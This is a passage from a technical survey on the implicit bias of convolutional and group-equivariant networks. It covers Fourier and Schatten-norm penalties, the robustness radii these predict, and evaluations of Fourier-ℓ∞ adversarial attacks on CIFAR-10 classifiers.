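An equivalent condition on frequency vectors appears in the dual of the semidefinite program of Jagadeesan and colleagues, who used it to prove their bounds on R_K. In this norm, the robust radius of a predictor scaled to margin 1 is 2/R_K(β).

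For the running example x = (3, 1, 1, 1), r[0] is 12 and the other autocorrelations are all 8. The largest eigenvalue is therefore 12 + 8(K − 1), and its eigenvector is the averaging filter with K equal entries. The best predictor is x passed through this filter twice, once forwards and once backwards, which multiplies each x̂[k] by |û[k]|².

| K | λ_K(x) | β̂ | Fourier-ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius | pixel-ℓ∞ radius |
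|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | (3, 1, 1, 1)/12 | 2 | 3.46 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | (6, 1, 0, 1)/20 | 2.5 | 3.24 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 28 | (27, 1, 1, 1)/84 | 2.8 | 3.10 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 36 | (1, 0, 0, 0)/3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

Each added filter entry moves the network from the fully connected solution towards the averaging predictor, making it more robust to perturbations in Fourier-ℓ∞ and less robust in the other two norms.

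Only the full-width filter isolates a single frequency here. On a one-dimensional input, a filter with K entries can have a zero coefficient at no more than K − 1 frequencies, because those zeros are roots of a polynomial of degree K − 1. A three-pixel filter can therefore remove at most two frequencies. It strengthens or weakens the others in broad bands, so "Fourier sparsity" is too strong a term for short filters.

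For a single training point, gradient descent does find these solutions. In the formulation of Yun and colleagues, a K-entry filter keeps only the first K rows of the full-width data matrix M(x). The weights again converge to the directions with the largest stretching factor, whose square is now λ_K(x)/D. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that with several training points, gradient descent is guaranteed only to converge to a stationary point of the smallest-weights problem. The stronger proof for full-width filters does not carry over because it treats each frequency separately, and the frequencies of a short filter cannot vary independently.

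### Low-pass or high-pass, depending on the data

For K = 2 and one training point, the best filter depends only on the sign of r[1], the correlation between neighbouring pixels. If r[1] is positive, the best filter is (1, 1), and the predictor is x with its high frequencies weakened. If it is negative, the best filter is (1, −1), which weakens the low frequencies. Yun and colleagues found these two cases when studying gradient descent on a single data point. Flipping the sign of the second and fourth pixels of the running example gives (3, −1, 1, −1), for which r[1] = −8. The network then ends at β̂ = (0, 1, 6, 1)/20, which is its solution for (3, 1, 1, 1) with the lowest and highest frequencies swapped.

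Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so a two-pixel filter trained on one photograph would be low-pass. A short filter therefore does not favour high frequencies on its own, which matters for the later claim that small kernels cause high-frequency adversarial perturbations. However, it does put more weight than a full-width filter on the weaker frequencies in the data, which in photographs are mostly the high ones.

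With several training points, the relevant correlation is that of z rather than those of the individual images, where z is the weighted sum of the points at the margin, each multiplied by its label. Suppose (4, 2, 4, 2) has label +1 and (2, 4, 2, 4) has label −1. Each image has r[1] = 32, but z is proportional to their difference, (2, −2, 2, −2), for which r[1] = −16, and the network converges to (1, −1, 1, −1)/4. The fully connected network converges to the same predictor, because the two images differ only in their highest frequency.

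### Colour images

A colour image has R = 3 values per pixel, so the linear predictor becomes a matrix B with one row per pixel and one column per colour. Each channel has a separate filter for every colour and a single set of output weights. The number of channels C can then matter even for one-dimensional inputs, because the network can express every linear predictor only if K · C is at least R (or D, if the input has fewer pixels than colours). For example, a single 1 × 1 filter can only form one fixed mixture of red, green and blue.

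Jagadeesan and colleagues found the penalty exactly at both ends:

- For K = 1 and C ≥ min(R, D), it is 2√D times the nuclear norm of B, the sum of its singular values.
- For K = D and any C, it is 2 · Σₖ √(Σᵣ |B̂[k, r]|²), which adds up the colours by their Euclidean length at each frequency and then sums over frequencies.

For a predictor of Euclidean length 1, the nuclear norm is 1 if all three colours have the same spatial pattern, and √3 if their patterns have equal length and are at right angles to each other. One-pixel filters therefore create a bias towards few colour mixtures, which a fully connected network lacks. With full-width filters, using a frequency adds less to the norm being minimised if another colour already uses it, so the colours tend to share frequencies.

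Both penalties again determine which perturbations the network resists best. The matrix of autocorrelations also contains correlations between different colours, and has R · K rows. At K = 1, the matrix's largest eigenvalue is the square of the perturbation's largest singular value. At K = D, the matching norm takes the Euclidean length across colours at each frequency and then the maximum over frequencies. This is the natural version of Fourier-ℓ∞ for colour images.

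For kernels in between, Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that the penalty stops depending on C once C ≥ R · K, which means 27 channels for 3 × 3 filters and three colours. They conjectured that C ≥ R is enough. The conjecture can't hold exactly for images, since the 4 × 4 example above, which has one value per pixel, violates it, but their experiments suggest that it is a good approximation.

### Measurements on digits and photographs

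To test these predictions, Jagadeesan and colleagues trained two-layer networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 128 MNIST images, small starting weights and the exponential loss. They stopped training at a loss of 10⁻⁶, rescaled the weights so that the margin was 1, and summed the squared weights. This sum is an upper bound on the learned predictor's penalty, and it was close to the penalty in the cases they could check. They repeated the experiment with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, after the convolution. The ranges below cover different numbers of channels, up to 8.

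| Kernel | Linear | ReLU | ReLU with bias terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| 3 × 3 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| 8 × 8 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 3.1 | 3.7–3.8 | 3.7 |
| 28 × 28 | 2.7–2.8 | 3.4–3.5 | 3.4–3.5 |

Kernel size had a large effect, while the number of channels had almost none. Going from 1 × 1 to 3 × 3 filters cut the linear network's sum by a factor of 2.3, where the bounds allow at most 3. This is consistent with the data, since the digits are drawn in thick strokes and their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. In the Fourier domain, the learned predictors were not sparse for 1 × 1 filters, somewhat sparse for 3 × 3 and very sparse for 28 × 28.

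The ReLU networks follow the same pattern, although no theorem here covers them. The evidence is limited to the size of the weights on an easy task with two classes. The table shows medians of five runs because training sometimes went wrong. In one set of runs with 1 × 1 filters, four ended at 11.4 and the fifth at 109.5. Jagadeesan and colleagues suspect that the fifth run converged to a stationary point that was not a local minimum.

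Jagadeesan and colleagues also computed the minimum values for linear networks, which are 9.32 for 1 × 1 filters and 2.10 for full width. (Their appendix swaps these two numbers by mistake, since a larger kernel can never raise the minimum.) The full-width network was therefore about 30% above its minimum, and its Fourier-ℓ∞ radius was only about three quarters of the largest possible one. Full-width networks with different numbers of channels also learned visibly different predictors with nearly the same sum of squares. They attribute this to the ℓ1 problem having several solutions. These solutions have the same Fourier-ℓ∞ radius but can have different radii in pixel norms.

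In another experiment, each digit sat in the top left corner of a blank 112 × 112 image. As the kernel grew, the learned predictor spread beyond the digit until it covered the whole image with repetitions of a pattern. It spread because the double filtering can extend the predictor by K − 1 pixels on every side when the filters are K pixels wide. A fully connected network that starts from small weights puts almost no weight on pixels that are blank in every training image, so an attacker gains almost nothing by changing them. A convolutional network with wide filters does put weight on these pixels, so an attacker can use them too.

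The CIFAR-10 task was to tell cars from dogs. The table gives the sum of squared weights for linear networks with one or three channels, using either circular convolution or zero padding.

| Kernel | Circular, C = 1 | Circular, C = 3 | Zero padding, C = 1 | Zero padding, C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 246 | 246 | 246 | 246 |
| 3 × 3 | 215 | 183 | 226 | 191 |
| 8 × 8 | 202 | 165 | 217 | 182 |
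| 20 × 20 | 131 | 124 | 177 | 155 |

With 3 × 3 and larger kernels, using fewer channels than colours worsened the results, although two channels were enough for 3 × 3 kernels. Increasing the number of channels from three to eight changed the results with circular padding by less than 1%. The 1 × 1 networks did equally well with one channel, which suggests that their best predictor needed only one mixture of colours.

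Going from 1 × 1 to 3 × 3 filters with three channels lowered the sum by a factor of only 1.35 for cars and dogs, compared with 2.3 for digits. The combination of images that separates cars from dogs is probably much less smooth than the one that separates zeros from ones. Training was also further from its limit, with a full-width network reaching 115 when the best possible value is 83.

### Zero padding

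Gunasekar and colleagues expected zero padding to behave much like circular convolution, and Jagadeesan and colleagues expected this only for small amounts of padding. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with both expectations. With three or more channels, zero padding raised the sum of squares by about 5% for 3 × 3 filters, about 10% for 8 × 8 and 22–25% for 20 × 20. A 3 × 3 filter overlaps the border of a 32 × 32 image at 12% of its positions, compared with 83% for a 20 × 20 filter.

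Zero padding also makes the matching norm depend on where a perturbation is. For example, a two-pixel filter might combine each pixel with its right neighbour, with pixels beyond the edge treated as zero. The autocorrelation matrix then contains the correlations between the image and its shifted copy, which has lost a pixel at the edge. For (3, 1, 1, 1), the matrix has rows (12, 5) and (5, 3), and its largest eigenvalue is 14.2. For (1, 3, 1, 1), the same strip moved by one pixel, the largest eigenvalue is 18.5. With circular convolution, both are 20. A perturbation at an edge that the filter only partly covers therefore has a smaller norm, and less effect in the worst case, than the same perturbation in the middle. The DFT also no longer diagonalizes the convolution, so exact statements about single frequencies no longer hold.

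### Shared weights, and stacks of short filters

Unlike in a fully connected layer, each unit in a layer with a short filter receives only a few neighbouring pixels, and all units share the same weights. *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks* (Dai, Karzand and Srebro, 2021) derives the penalties of many linear architectures, including a two-layer network that keeps the limited windows but drops the weight sharing, which separates the two effects. For this network, the matching norm is, up to a constant factor, the largest Euclidean length of the perturbation within any single hidden unit's window.

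With two-pixel windows on the running example, the best such predictor puts all its weight on a window that contains the bright pixel, for instance (3, 1, 0, 0)/10. Its Fourier-ℓ∞ radius is about 1.6, compared with 2 for the fully connected network and 2.5 for the convolutional network with the same window size. Local windows alone thus favour predictors that use few pixels, and the preference for few frequencies comes from sharing the weights.

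For L-layer networks with full-width filters and several outputs, such as one per class, Dai and colleagues found the penalty

L · Σₖ ‖B̂[k]‖₂^(2/L),

where B̂[k] lists the coefficients of all outputs at frequency k. The classes share frequencies here, much as colours do in a two-layer network. Dai and colleagues also treated filters of restricted width and describe their results as similar to those of Jagadeesan and colleagues.

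The argument behind the Euclidean lower bound extends to stacks of short filters when applied one layer at a time. If a linear network with L − 1 convolution layers of kernel size K reaches the smallest sum of squared weights, its ℓ2 radius is at least 1/K^((L−1)/2) of the largest possible. With 3 × 3 filters (K = 9), this fraction is 1/3 for one convolution layer, 1/9 for two and 1/27 for three. The bound therefore guarantees closeness to the Euclidean norm only for shallow networks.

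Stacking layers also makes the predictor depend on the starting weights again. Suppose two layers of two-pixel filters precede the output layer in the running example. If both filters average neighbouring pixels, the predictor is β̂ = (12, 1, 0, 1)/38, with a Fourier-ℓ∞ radius of 2.7. At a second local optimum, both filters subtract neighbouring pixels, which gives the high-pass predictor β̂ = (0, 1, 4, 1)/6, with a radius of 1. Gradient descent with small steps reaches this second optimum if both filters start close to (1, −1) and the output weights start aligned with the data, even though neighbouring pixels of x are positively correlated. With one short filter, this happens only from starting points that random initialization has zero probability of producing.

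Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen showed that training convolutional networks with an explicit penalty on squared weights is equivalent to solving a convex problem. For linear convolutions, this problem again involves an ℓ1 norm of Fourier coefficients. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that Pilanci and Ergen's analysis makes the result independent of the number of channels only above a threshold that can be as large as the number of training examples.

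More recent work studies nonlinear networks. *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?* (2024) gives upper and lower bounds, based on two notions of rank, on the representation cost of deep ReLU networks with circular convolutions. In its experiments, middle layers keep only a few frequencies, mostly low ones. The analysis uses filters the same size as the input, so it does not establish what 3 × 3 kernels do in a deep nonlinear network.

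## Networks built on other symmetry groups

An ordinary convolutional network shifts its filters across the image, and the discrete Fourier transform makes shifts simple. Other networks also rotate or mirror their filters. Every such set of transformations has its own Fourier transform. Lawrence, Georgiev and colleagues (2022) proved in *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* that gradient descent on the matching linear network favours predictors that are sparse in that transform.

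### Groups and group convolution

A group is a set of transformations that includes the combination of any two members, the inverse of every member, and the identity, which changes nothing. The D circular shifts of a strip of D pixels form a group. So do the eight transformations that map a square onto itself: rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and reflections in the horizontal axis, the vertical axis and the two diagonals. Shifts commute, meaning their order makes no difference, but the symmetries of the square do not all commute. For example, a quarter turn followed by a left-right flip gives a reflection in one diagonal, and doing the flip first gives a reflection in the other.

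A layer is equivariant to a group if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way, and invariant if the output stays the same. Circular convolution is equivariant to shifts, because moving the image by two pixels moves the output by two pixels. Group convolution extends this to any finite group G. The input x and the filter w each assign one number to every transformation, and

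(x ⋆ w)(u) = (1/√|G|) · Σᵥ x(uv) · w(v),

where |G| is the number of transformations and uv is the combination of u and v. For the square, x has eight entries, which could be the responses of one fixed filter applied to an image in eight orientations. For shifts, uv is a shift by u + v pixels, and the formula is the cross-correlation that deep-learning software computes. The name "convolution" is therefore slightly loose, as *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (2024) points out.

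Lawrence and colleagues studied linear networks with one or more full-width group convolutions and a fully connected output layer. Such a network again reduces to a linear predictor β, now with one weight per transformation.

### Matrices in place of frequencies

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each transformation in the group, so that the matrix for two transformations combined is the product of their matrices. It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all of its matrices into smaller blocks. For the group of shifts, each irreducible representation corresponds to an ordinary frequency k and assigns the single number e^(−2πi·kp/D) to a shift by p pixels.

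The symmetry group of the square has five irreducible representations. Four of them assign +1 or −1 to each transformation (one, for instance, assigns +1 to rotations and −1 to reflections). The fifth assigns the 2 × 2 matrix that carries out the transformation in the plane, such as the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) for a quarter turn. Matrices are needed because some of the square's symmetries do not commute, so single numbers cannot fully represent the group.

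The Fourier coefficient of x at a representation ρ is

x̂(ρ) = (1/√|G|) · Σᵤ x(u) · ρ(u),

a matrix of the same size as ρ. The eight entries of an input on the square's group become four numbers and one 2 × 2 matrix. Euclidean length and inner products stay the same if each matrix counts d_ρ times, where d_ρ is its number of rows.

### Low rank as the new sparsity

Group convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients as matrices, so the predictor of a two-layer network has β̂(ρ) = ŵ₂(ρ) · ŵ₁(ρ). For L layers, Lawrence and colleagues proved that the direction of β tends to that of a stationary point of

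minimize Σ_ρ d_ρ · Σᵢ σᵢ(β̂(ρ))^(2/L) subject to y⟨β, x⟩ ≥ 1 for every training point,

where σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values (stretching factors) of each matrix. The p-Schatten norm of a matrix is the ℓp norm of its singular values, so the objective is a power of the 2/L-Schatten norm of all the Fourier matrices together. It favours zero singular values, which means matrices of low rank. A network can therefore drop a representation entirely, or keep it and use only some of its directions.

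For the group of shifts, d_ρ is 1 and every Fourier coefficient is a single number, whose only singular value is its magnitude. The objective is then Σ |β̂[k]|^(2/L), the known penalty for ordinary convolution.

As before, the argument starts from the fact that training ends at a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights. If two matrices have product M, the smallest possible sum of their squared entries is twice the sum of M's singular values. This minimum is reached when the singular values of each factor are the square roots of M's, so each singular direction behaves like one frequency in the ordinary case. The sum of the entries' magnitudes would be the wrong penalty, because an irreducible representation is unique only up to a rotation of its coordinates, and such a rotation changes the entries but not the singular values.

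The stationarity conditions are harder to use because the factors no longer commute. Let z again be the weighted sum of the training points at the margin, each multiplied by its label. In a two-layer network, stationarity requires ŵ₂ = ẑ · ŵ₁† and ŵ₁ = ŵ₂† · ẑ at every representation, where the dagger denotes the conjugate transpose. Lawrence and colleagues multiplied such equations together and found that ẑ has singular value 1 along every singular direction of β̂ with a nonzero singular value.

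A minimum also requires that ẑ have no singular value above 1 along the unused directions. Gunasekar and colleagues used the growth rates of the weights to prove the corresponding statement for ordinary convolution. Lawrence and colleagues assumed the condition on ẑ for two-layer networks, and said they believe a finer analysis could prove it. The theorem does not need this assumption for deeper networks, but their optimization problem is not convex, so the stationary point may be a poor solution. At every depth, the theorem also assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction.

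For commutative groups, they gave a theorem with weaker assumptions, taken from Yun and colleagues. It does not assume that the gradient converges in direction, an assumption Yun and colleagues later had to restore. Another extension covers infinite groups, such as the rotations of a sphere, if the inputs and filters use only finitely many representations.

The bias towards low rank may also depend on training with plain gradient descent. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained products of two matrices to recover a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. Gradient descent reached a relative error below 0.3. At every step size where Adam fitted the measurements equally well, its error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58. Adam did worse because it rescales each weight separately, which makes its path depend on the choice of coordinates.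 Each β̂(ρ) in a two-layer group-convolutional network is a similar product, so Adam probably weakens the bias there too, although Singh's experiments did not include group convolution.

### The robustness prediction

For two layers the objective is a norm of β, and its dual follows from the same reasoning as for ordinary frequencies. For any perturbation δ of the input,

⟨β, δ⟩ ≤ (Σ_ρ d_ρ · Σᵢ σᵢ(β̂(ρ))) · max_ρ σ₁(δ̂(ρ)),

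where σ₁ is the largest singular value. Equality holds when δ̂(ρ) has the same singular directions as β̂(ρ) and all its singular values are equal. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the network should therefore have the largest possible robust radius against perturbations measured by their largest singular value over all representations. For shifts, this is the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm. In general it is the largest factor by which convolution with δ can lengthen a filter.

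Lawrence and colleagues made no claim about robustness, and this prediction appears to be neither published nor tested.

In a small example, the only training input is a function on the symmetry group of the square, with label +1. Its value is 3 at the identity, −1 at the half turn, 1 at the reflection in the horizontal axis and 0 elsewhere. Leaving out the common factor 1/√8, its Fourier coefficients are the numbers 3, 1, 3 and 1 and a 2 × 2 matrix with 5 and 3 on the diagonal. The largest singular value is 5, so the two-layer network puts all its weight on that direction. With a single training point, the unproved assumption is unnecessary, because the weights along this direction grow fastest. The resulting predictor is 1/5 at the identity and the horizontal-axis reflection, −1/5 at the half turn and the vertical-axis reflection, and 0 at the other four elements. A fully connected network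 ends at the training input divided by 11.

| Norm of the perturbation | Group-convolutional | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| largest singular value | 1.77 | 1.30 |
| ℓ1 | 5 | 3.67 |
| ℓ2 | 2.5 | 3.32 |
| ℓ∞ | 1.25 | 2.2 |

These are robust radii, and they follow the same pattern as ordinary convolution on (3, 1, 1, 1). The network is more robust in its own norm and, on this input, in ℓ1, but less robust in ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

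Lawrence and colleagues used a version of the uncertainty principle for groups, which Meshulam proved in 1992:

(number of nonzero entries of β) × Σ_ρ d_ρ · rank β̂(ρ) ≥ |G|.

The predictor in the example has four nonzero entries and one 2 × 2 matrix of rank 1, so the product is 4 × 2 = 8, the smallest possible value. In general, a low-rank predictor must be nonzero on many group elements. The trade-off between radii also carries over. The ℓ∞ radius times the singular-value radius is at most the squared ℓ2 radius divided by √|G|, and in the example both sides equal 2.21.

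### Experiments on several groups

Lawrence and colleagues compared three linear architectures: a group-convolutional network, an ordinary convolutional network and a fully connected one. All had three layers and fitted their training data perfectly. The tasks used

- the eight symmetries of the square, with inputs of random normal numbers;
- the 60 symmetries of a regular 30-sided polygon, also with random inputs;
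- a more elaborate group of 200 elements, whose representations have up to eight rows, with ten random inputs;
- the shifts, quarter turns and reflections of a 28 × 28 grid, with the MNIST digits 1 and 5.

The group-convolutional network ended with the smallest Schatten norm in Fourier space. On the polygon group, where a predictor has four single coefficients and fourteen 2 × 2 matrices, most of the matrices vanished entirely. The entries within each remaining matrix were roughly equal in size, which suggests rank 1. The fully connected network did not show this pattern. The ordinary convolutional network showed it partially, probably because the representations of shifts resemble those of the polygon group.

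For the square, they also computed a benchmark, the smallest Schatten norm of any predictor that fits the data, and the network's norm approached it during training. The exact minimum is hard to find for three layers because the problem is not convex, so they solved a convex relaxation. The agreement supports the theorem, but the problems were small, and the researchers measured norms on training data, not robustness or accuracy on new data.

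They then added ReLUs between the layers. Such a network has no single β, so they approximated it with a linear function around each data point, computed the Schatten norm of each approximation and averaged the norms. The same tendency appeared on the polygon group, on MNIST digits with a final pooling layer, and in a spherical convolutional network trained on digits projected onto a sphere. This evidence is only local, since each approximation describes the network only for small changes to its own image, and the approximations at two images may use different representations.

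### Classifiers that ignore the transformation

The networks discussed so far are equivariant up to the last layer, but the classifier as a whole is not invariant. When the input is a function on the group, the only invariant linear classifiers are multiples of the input's average. In *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks*, Chen and Zhu (2023) therefore argued that the result of Lawrence and colleagues cannot explain why built-in symmetry helps networks generalize.

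Chen and Zhu studied linear steerable networks, a broad class of equivariant networks whose designers choose how each layer's features transform. The inputs are ordinary images, the group rearranges their pixels, and the output is invariant. If the transformations preserve lengths and the loss falls below 1 at some point, gradient flow converges in direction to the invariant classifier with the largest Euclidean margin, with no Fourier penalty. The output depends on an image only through the average of all its transformed copies, and on these averages the network has the same bias as a fully connected one. A fully connected network trained on all the transformed copies reaches the same classifier.

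Chen and Zhu also proved that the invariant network's margin on the transformed copies is never smaller than that of a fully connected network trained on the original images alone. They interpret this as improved ℓ2 robustness, but invariance can reduce robustness on the originals. For example, if a 3 × 3 training image has the value 3 in the centre, 4 in one corner and 0 elsewhere, the fully connected network has an ℓ2 radius of 5 on that image, but only 1.8 on copies with the 4 in another corner. A network invariant to the square's symmetries spreads its corner weight over all four corners and has a radius of 3.6 on every copy, including the original.

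The loss is greater when the group moves every pixel to every position, as shifts do. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, proved that a shift-invariant linear classifier can use only an image's average brightness. In their example, one class contains a single image of a white dot on a grey background, and the other contains a single image of a black dot on the same background. An unrestricted linear classifier has an ℓ2 radius of 1 at every image size, but a shift-invariant one has a radius of 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels. Trained nonlinear networks came close to both values. Fully connected networks were also more robust than shift-invariant convolutional ones on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images. For rotations, Singla and colleagues cite Kamath and colleagues (2020), who found that training for more rotation invariance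 lowered adversarial robustness, including that of group-equivariant networks.

Part of the link with transformed training data extends to nonlinear networks. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that with an equivariant network and an invariant loss, the gradient does not depend on the orientation of each training example, so the network learns the same solution from upright images as from randomly rotated ones. The proof does not cover the networks of Lawrence and colleagues, whose fully connected output layer distinguishes orientations.

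### Attacks on equivariant networks

Built-in symmetry helps most clearly when the attacker can use only transformations in the group. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) tested three rotation-equivariant architectures and found them less vulnerable to geometric attacks. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) added positional encodings, which break shift invariance, to a shift-invariant ImageNet classifier. Keeping the encodings after training reduced accuracy under the worst circular shift, and removing them restored the original consistency. The difference was much smaller under more realistic shifts, such as moving the crop window.

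For perturbations of individual pixels, the evidence is weaker. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) trained networks with rotation- and scale-equivariant layers on CIFAR-10 and tested them against two attacks: FGSM, which takes one step along the sign of the loss gradient, and PGD, which takes many smaller steps. Under PGD with a perturbation size of 0.03, a ten-layer, fully rotation-equivariant network kept 52.4% accuracy, compared with 54.0% for an ordinary network with adversarial training. At 0.05, the figures were 37.8% and 42.1%.

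Accuracy that high without adversarial training is unusual and needs confirmation with stronger attacks. The paper's theory does not explain it. Its central theorem implies that the gradient has the same size at an image and at its rotated copies, which makes them equally robust but does not make any of them more robust. The partly equivariant networks gave mixed results. On blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of size 0.01, the network with one added rotation branch averaged 13.6% accuracy and the ordinary network 7.3%, while the other three equivariant designs averaged about 3%.

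*Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) compared two ways to defend a simulated equivariant quantum classifier against perturbations computed on other models. One was adversarial training, and the other was a projection that suppresses selected features. The projection helped more than adversarial training against attacks computed on convolutional networks, but less against attacks computed on simpler models.

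## Attacks defined in the Fourier basis

The claim that convolutional networks are unusually robust in Fourier-ℓ∞ so far rests on theorems about linear networks and one test on synthetic data. To test it on deep networks that classify photographs, Faghri and colleagues built an attack whose budget limits Fourier coefficients instead of pixels. Researchers usually design a new attack to fool existing models, but Faghri describes this one as the reverse because it uses the perturbations that the theory predicts convolutional networks will resist best.

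### The Fourier-ℓ∞ attack

A deep network has no single β. For small changes to an image, the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels takes its place, because a small perturbation δ raises the loss by about ⟨g, δ⟩. One step of the attack goes as follows:

- compute g and its Fourier coefficients ĝ[k];
- give every coefficient the magnitude ε but keep its phase, so that δ̂[k] = ε · ĝ[k] / |ĝ[k]|;
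- transform δ̂ back into pixels and add the result to the image.

By the inequality behind the Fourier-ℓ∞ radius, ⟨g, δ⟩ is at most ε‖ĝ‖₁, and this δ reaches that value, so one step is the best possible attack on a linear classifier. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the attack recomputes it and repeats the step. The steps can add up to a perturbation with Fourier coefficients larger than ε in magnitude, and a projection then shrinks those coefficients back to magnitude ε.

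Suppose the gradient on a four-pixel image is g = (3, 3, 0, −1). Its Fourier coefficients are (2.5, 1.5 − 2i, 0.5, 1.5 + 2i), with magnitudes 2.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 2.5. Rescaling each coefficient to magnitude ε gives δ̂ = ε · (1, 0.6 − 0.8i, 1, 0.6 + 0.8i), which in pixels is δ = ε · (1.6, 0.8, 0.4, −0.8). The loss rises by about 8ε, which equals ε‖ĝ‖₁.

The attack manipulates complex numbers, but the result is a real image. Dividing ĝ[k] and ĝ[D − k] by their common magnitude leaves them complex conjugates, so the imaginary parts of their waves still cancel. The coefficients of the constant and alternating waves are already real and become +ε or −ε. Rounding errors leave tiny imaginary parts, which Faghri and colleagues remove.

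The attack gives every frequency a coefficient of the same magnitude, however strong the gradient is there. In the example, the alternating wave has a fifth of the constant wave's gradient but receives an equally large coefficient. Only the phases therefore determine where in the image the perturbation is strong. In the published examples, Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations concentrate around details of the object, while pixel-ℓ∞ perturbations look like noise.

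To restrict the attack to a frequency band, one replaces ε with a separate limit for each frequency and sets the limits outside the band to zero. The limits at k and D − k must match for the image to stay real-valued. In the example, an attack raises the loss by 2.5ε if it uses only the constant wave, by 5ε if it uses only the one-cycle wave, and by 0.5ε if it uses only the alternation. Faghri suggests choosing the limits so that the perturbations resemble natural corruptions such as blur.

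### How much a budget of 8/255 allows

Pixel-ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 commonly use a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Faghri and colleagues use the same number for Fourier coefficients, where it allows a much larger change to a single pixel. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 coefficients per colour channel. If the transform preserves length and all the waves peak at the same pixel, they can change that pixel by 1,024 · (8/255)/32, or about 1.0, which is the full range from black to white.

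| Perturbation with budget 8/255 | Largest change to one value | ℓ2 norm over three channels |
|---|---|---|
| pixel-ℓ∞, every value changed fully | 0.03 | 1.74 |
| Fourier-ℓ∞, all waves peaking at one pixel | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| Fourier-ℓ∞, random phases | about 0.12 | 1.74 |

The number has some justification, because the two budgets allow perturbations of the same Euclidean length. But that length is 3.5 times the ℓ2 radius of 0.5 commonly used for this dataset, and the Fourier budget allows all of it to be concentrated in a single pixel.

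These figures depend on the scaling of the transform. Faghri and colleagues define it with the factor 1/√D, which preserves length. Many software libraries omit this factor by default and divide by D in the inverse transform. Under that convention, a budget of 8/255 would allow perturbations only 1/32 as large, with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.054. Faghri reports checking the scaling only for the experiments on linear networks.

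The CIFAR-10 results provide an indirect check on which scaling of the Fourier transform was used. At a budget of 20/255, every model misclassified almost every image, including models trained against ℓ2 attacks. The software's default scaling is very unlikely, because it would limit the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to 0.14, and some of these models were trained to withstand perturbations several times that size. With the length-preserving transform, the norm can reach 4.3, which makes the failures unsurprising. Faghri calls perturbations of this size "perceptually small", but the budget allows almost nine times the usual ℓ2 radius.

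### The evaluation on CIFAR-10

Faghri and colleagues attacked 25 networks from RobustBench, a public benchmark of models with some defence against perturbations. One network had standard training, ten were adversarially trained against pixel-ℓ∞ attacks, eight were adversarially trained against ℓ2 attacks, and six were trained for corrupted images. The attack ran for 20 steps without restarts and used two loss functions from AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. The budgets ran from 0 to 8/255 in increments of 0.5/255. They reported each model's radius as the largest budget at which its accuracy on test images was at most 1% below its accuracy without an attack.

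Models trained only for corrupted images had radii similar to those of adversarially trained models. This is a little surprising, but it may be partly because the radius, as defined, depends only on the few most fragile images. This radius also differs from the one in the theory, which covers training images and permits no errors.

An earlier version of the paper instead reported accuracies at a fixed budget of 8/255:

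| Training | Accuracy without attack | Under Fourier-ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 94.8% | 23.4% |
| against pixel-ℓ∞ (two models) | 88.3% and 89.7% | 82.3% and 83.9% |
| against ℓ2 (two models) | 88.5% and 91.1% | 84.2% and 86.8% |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the later result. The adversarially trained models lost 4 to 6 percentage points at 8/255, yet all models had almost zero accuracy at 20/255, a budget only 2.5 times as large. Adversarially trained networks usually lose accuracy much more gradually. The attack or its scaling may have changed between the two versions, so it is safer not to combine their results.

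Faghri and colleagues concluded from the earlier table that the implicit bias of deep nonlinear networks does not match that of linear ones. The results partly support this. In the linear theory, no training method can beat plain gradient descent on a two-layer convolutional network in Fourier-ℓ∞ robustness, but in these results adversarial training beats standard training by about 60 points. The comparison is loose because, as they acknowledge, the theory gives no guarantee for test images or for budgets beyond the largest achievable radius. Still, it counts against the strongest version of the claim, that ordinary training of a deep convolutional network gives the best possible Fourier-ℓ∞ robustness.

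The evaluation cannot test the weaker and more useful claim that convolution shifts robustness towards Fourier-ℓ∞ and away from other norms. All 25 networks are convolutional, so their results against the attack, good or bad, cannot show whether fully connected networks would do worse. Most of the networks also had adversarial training, which explicitly favours robustness in a pixel norm and can hide any bias from the architecture. A typical 3 × 3 filter is also far from full width. Even for a linear network with one such convolution layer, the theory guarantees only about 9% of the best Fourier-ℓ∞ radius on a 32 × 32 image.

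The defences in this evaluation date from 2019 to 2021, so the results do not show how current vision models, especially those without convolution, respond to Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks.

### Perturbations made of a single wave

The Fourier-ℓ∞ attack spreads its budget over all frequencies. An attacker can also put the whole budget into a single frequency, and according to the theory a convolutional network should be vulnerable to such an attack. A predictor with few nonzero Fourier coefficients tends to have at least one large coefficient, and the largest coefficient determines the Fourier-ℓ1 radius. Tsuzuku and Sato had already studied these perturbations in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), but their explanation does not involve training.

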